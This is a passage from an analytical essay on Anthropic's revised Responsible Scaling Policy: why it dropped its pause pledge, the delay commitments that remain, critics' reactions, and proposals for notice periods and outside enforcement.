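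Anthropic gave three connected reasons. Ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade others that the risk was real, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards also might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had found that protecting a model against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but said this would have defeated the pledge's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moved.

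The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. When a careless competitor is close behind, and commercial pressure is likely to be greatest, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one.

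According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, someone at Anthropic replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed for this if other developers did not make similar commitments. A commenter on that post says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

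The policy was revisable, as the reply says, but the timing of the change weakens the reply. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that the situation it fears, where a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, has not yet arisen. OpenAI's 2025 framework still had a rule for halting development. Anthropic therefore dropped its pledge in anticipation of a conflict with competitors, before one had occurred.

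The case supports the objection that a company can rewrite its rules, and it weakens the argument about pressure. Setting a threshold early did not bind Anthropic at the difficult moment, because the company changed the rule beforehand. The argument about preparation holds up better, since the safeguards Anthropic built under the old policy remain in use. Anthropic also still publishes safety goals, although they are not binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met a goal for testing its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early.

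Anthropic was still willing to delay after it dropped the pledge. It postponed its next model, and on 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. A voluntary delay can be useful, but the company can shorten it at any time.

A notice period would make such rules harder to loosen under pressure. Anthropic's board can currently approve a change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it. If the company had to announce any weaker threshold three months before it took effect, employees and regulators could object first, and the company could not relax a threshold in the week a model reached it. The company could still abolish the notice period, so a binding rule needs outside enforcement. Amodei now proposes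 legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working within the companies, and limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors.
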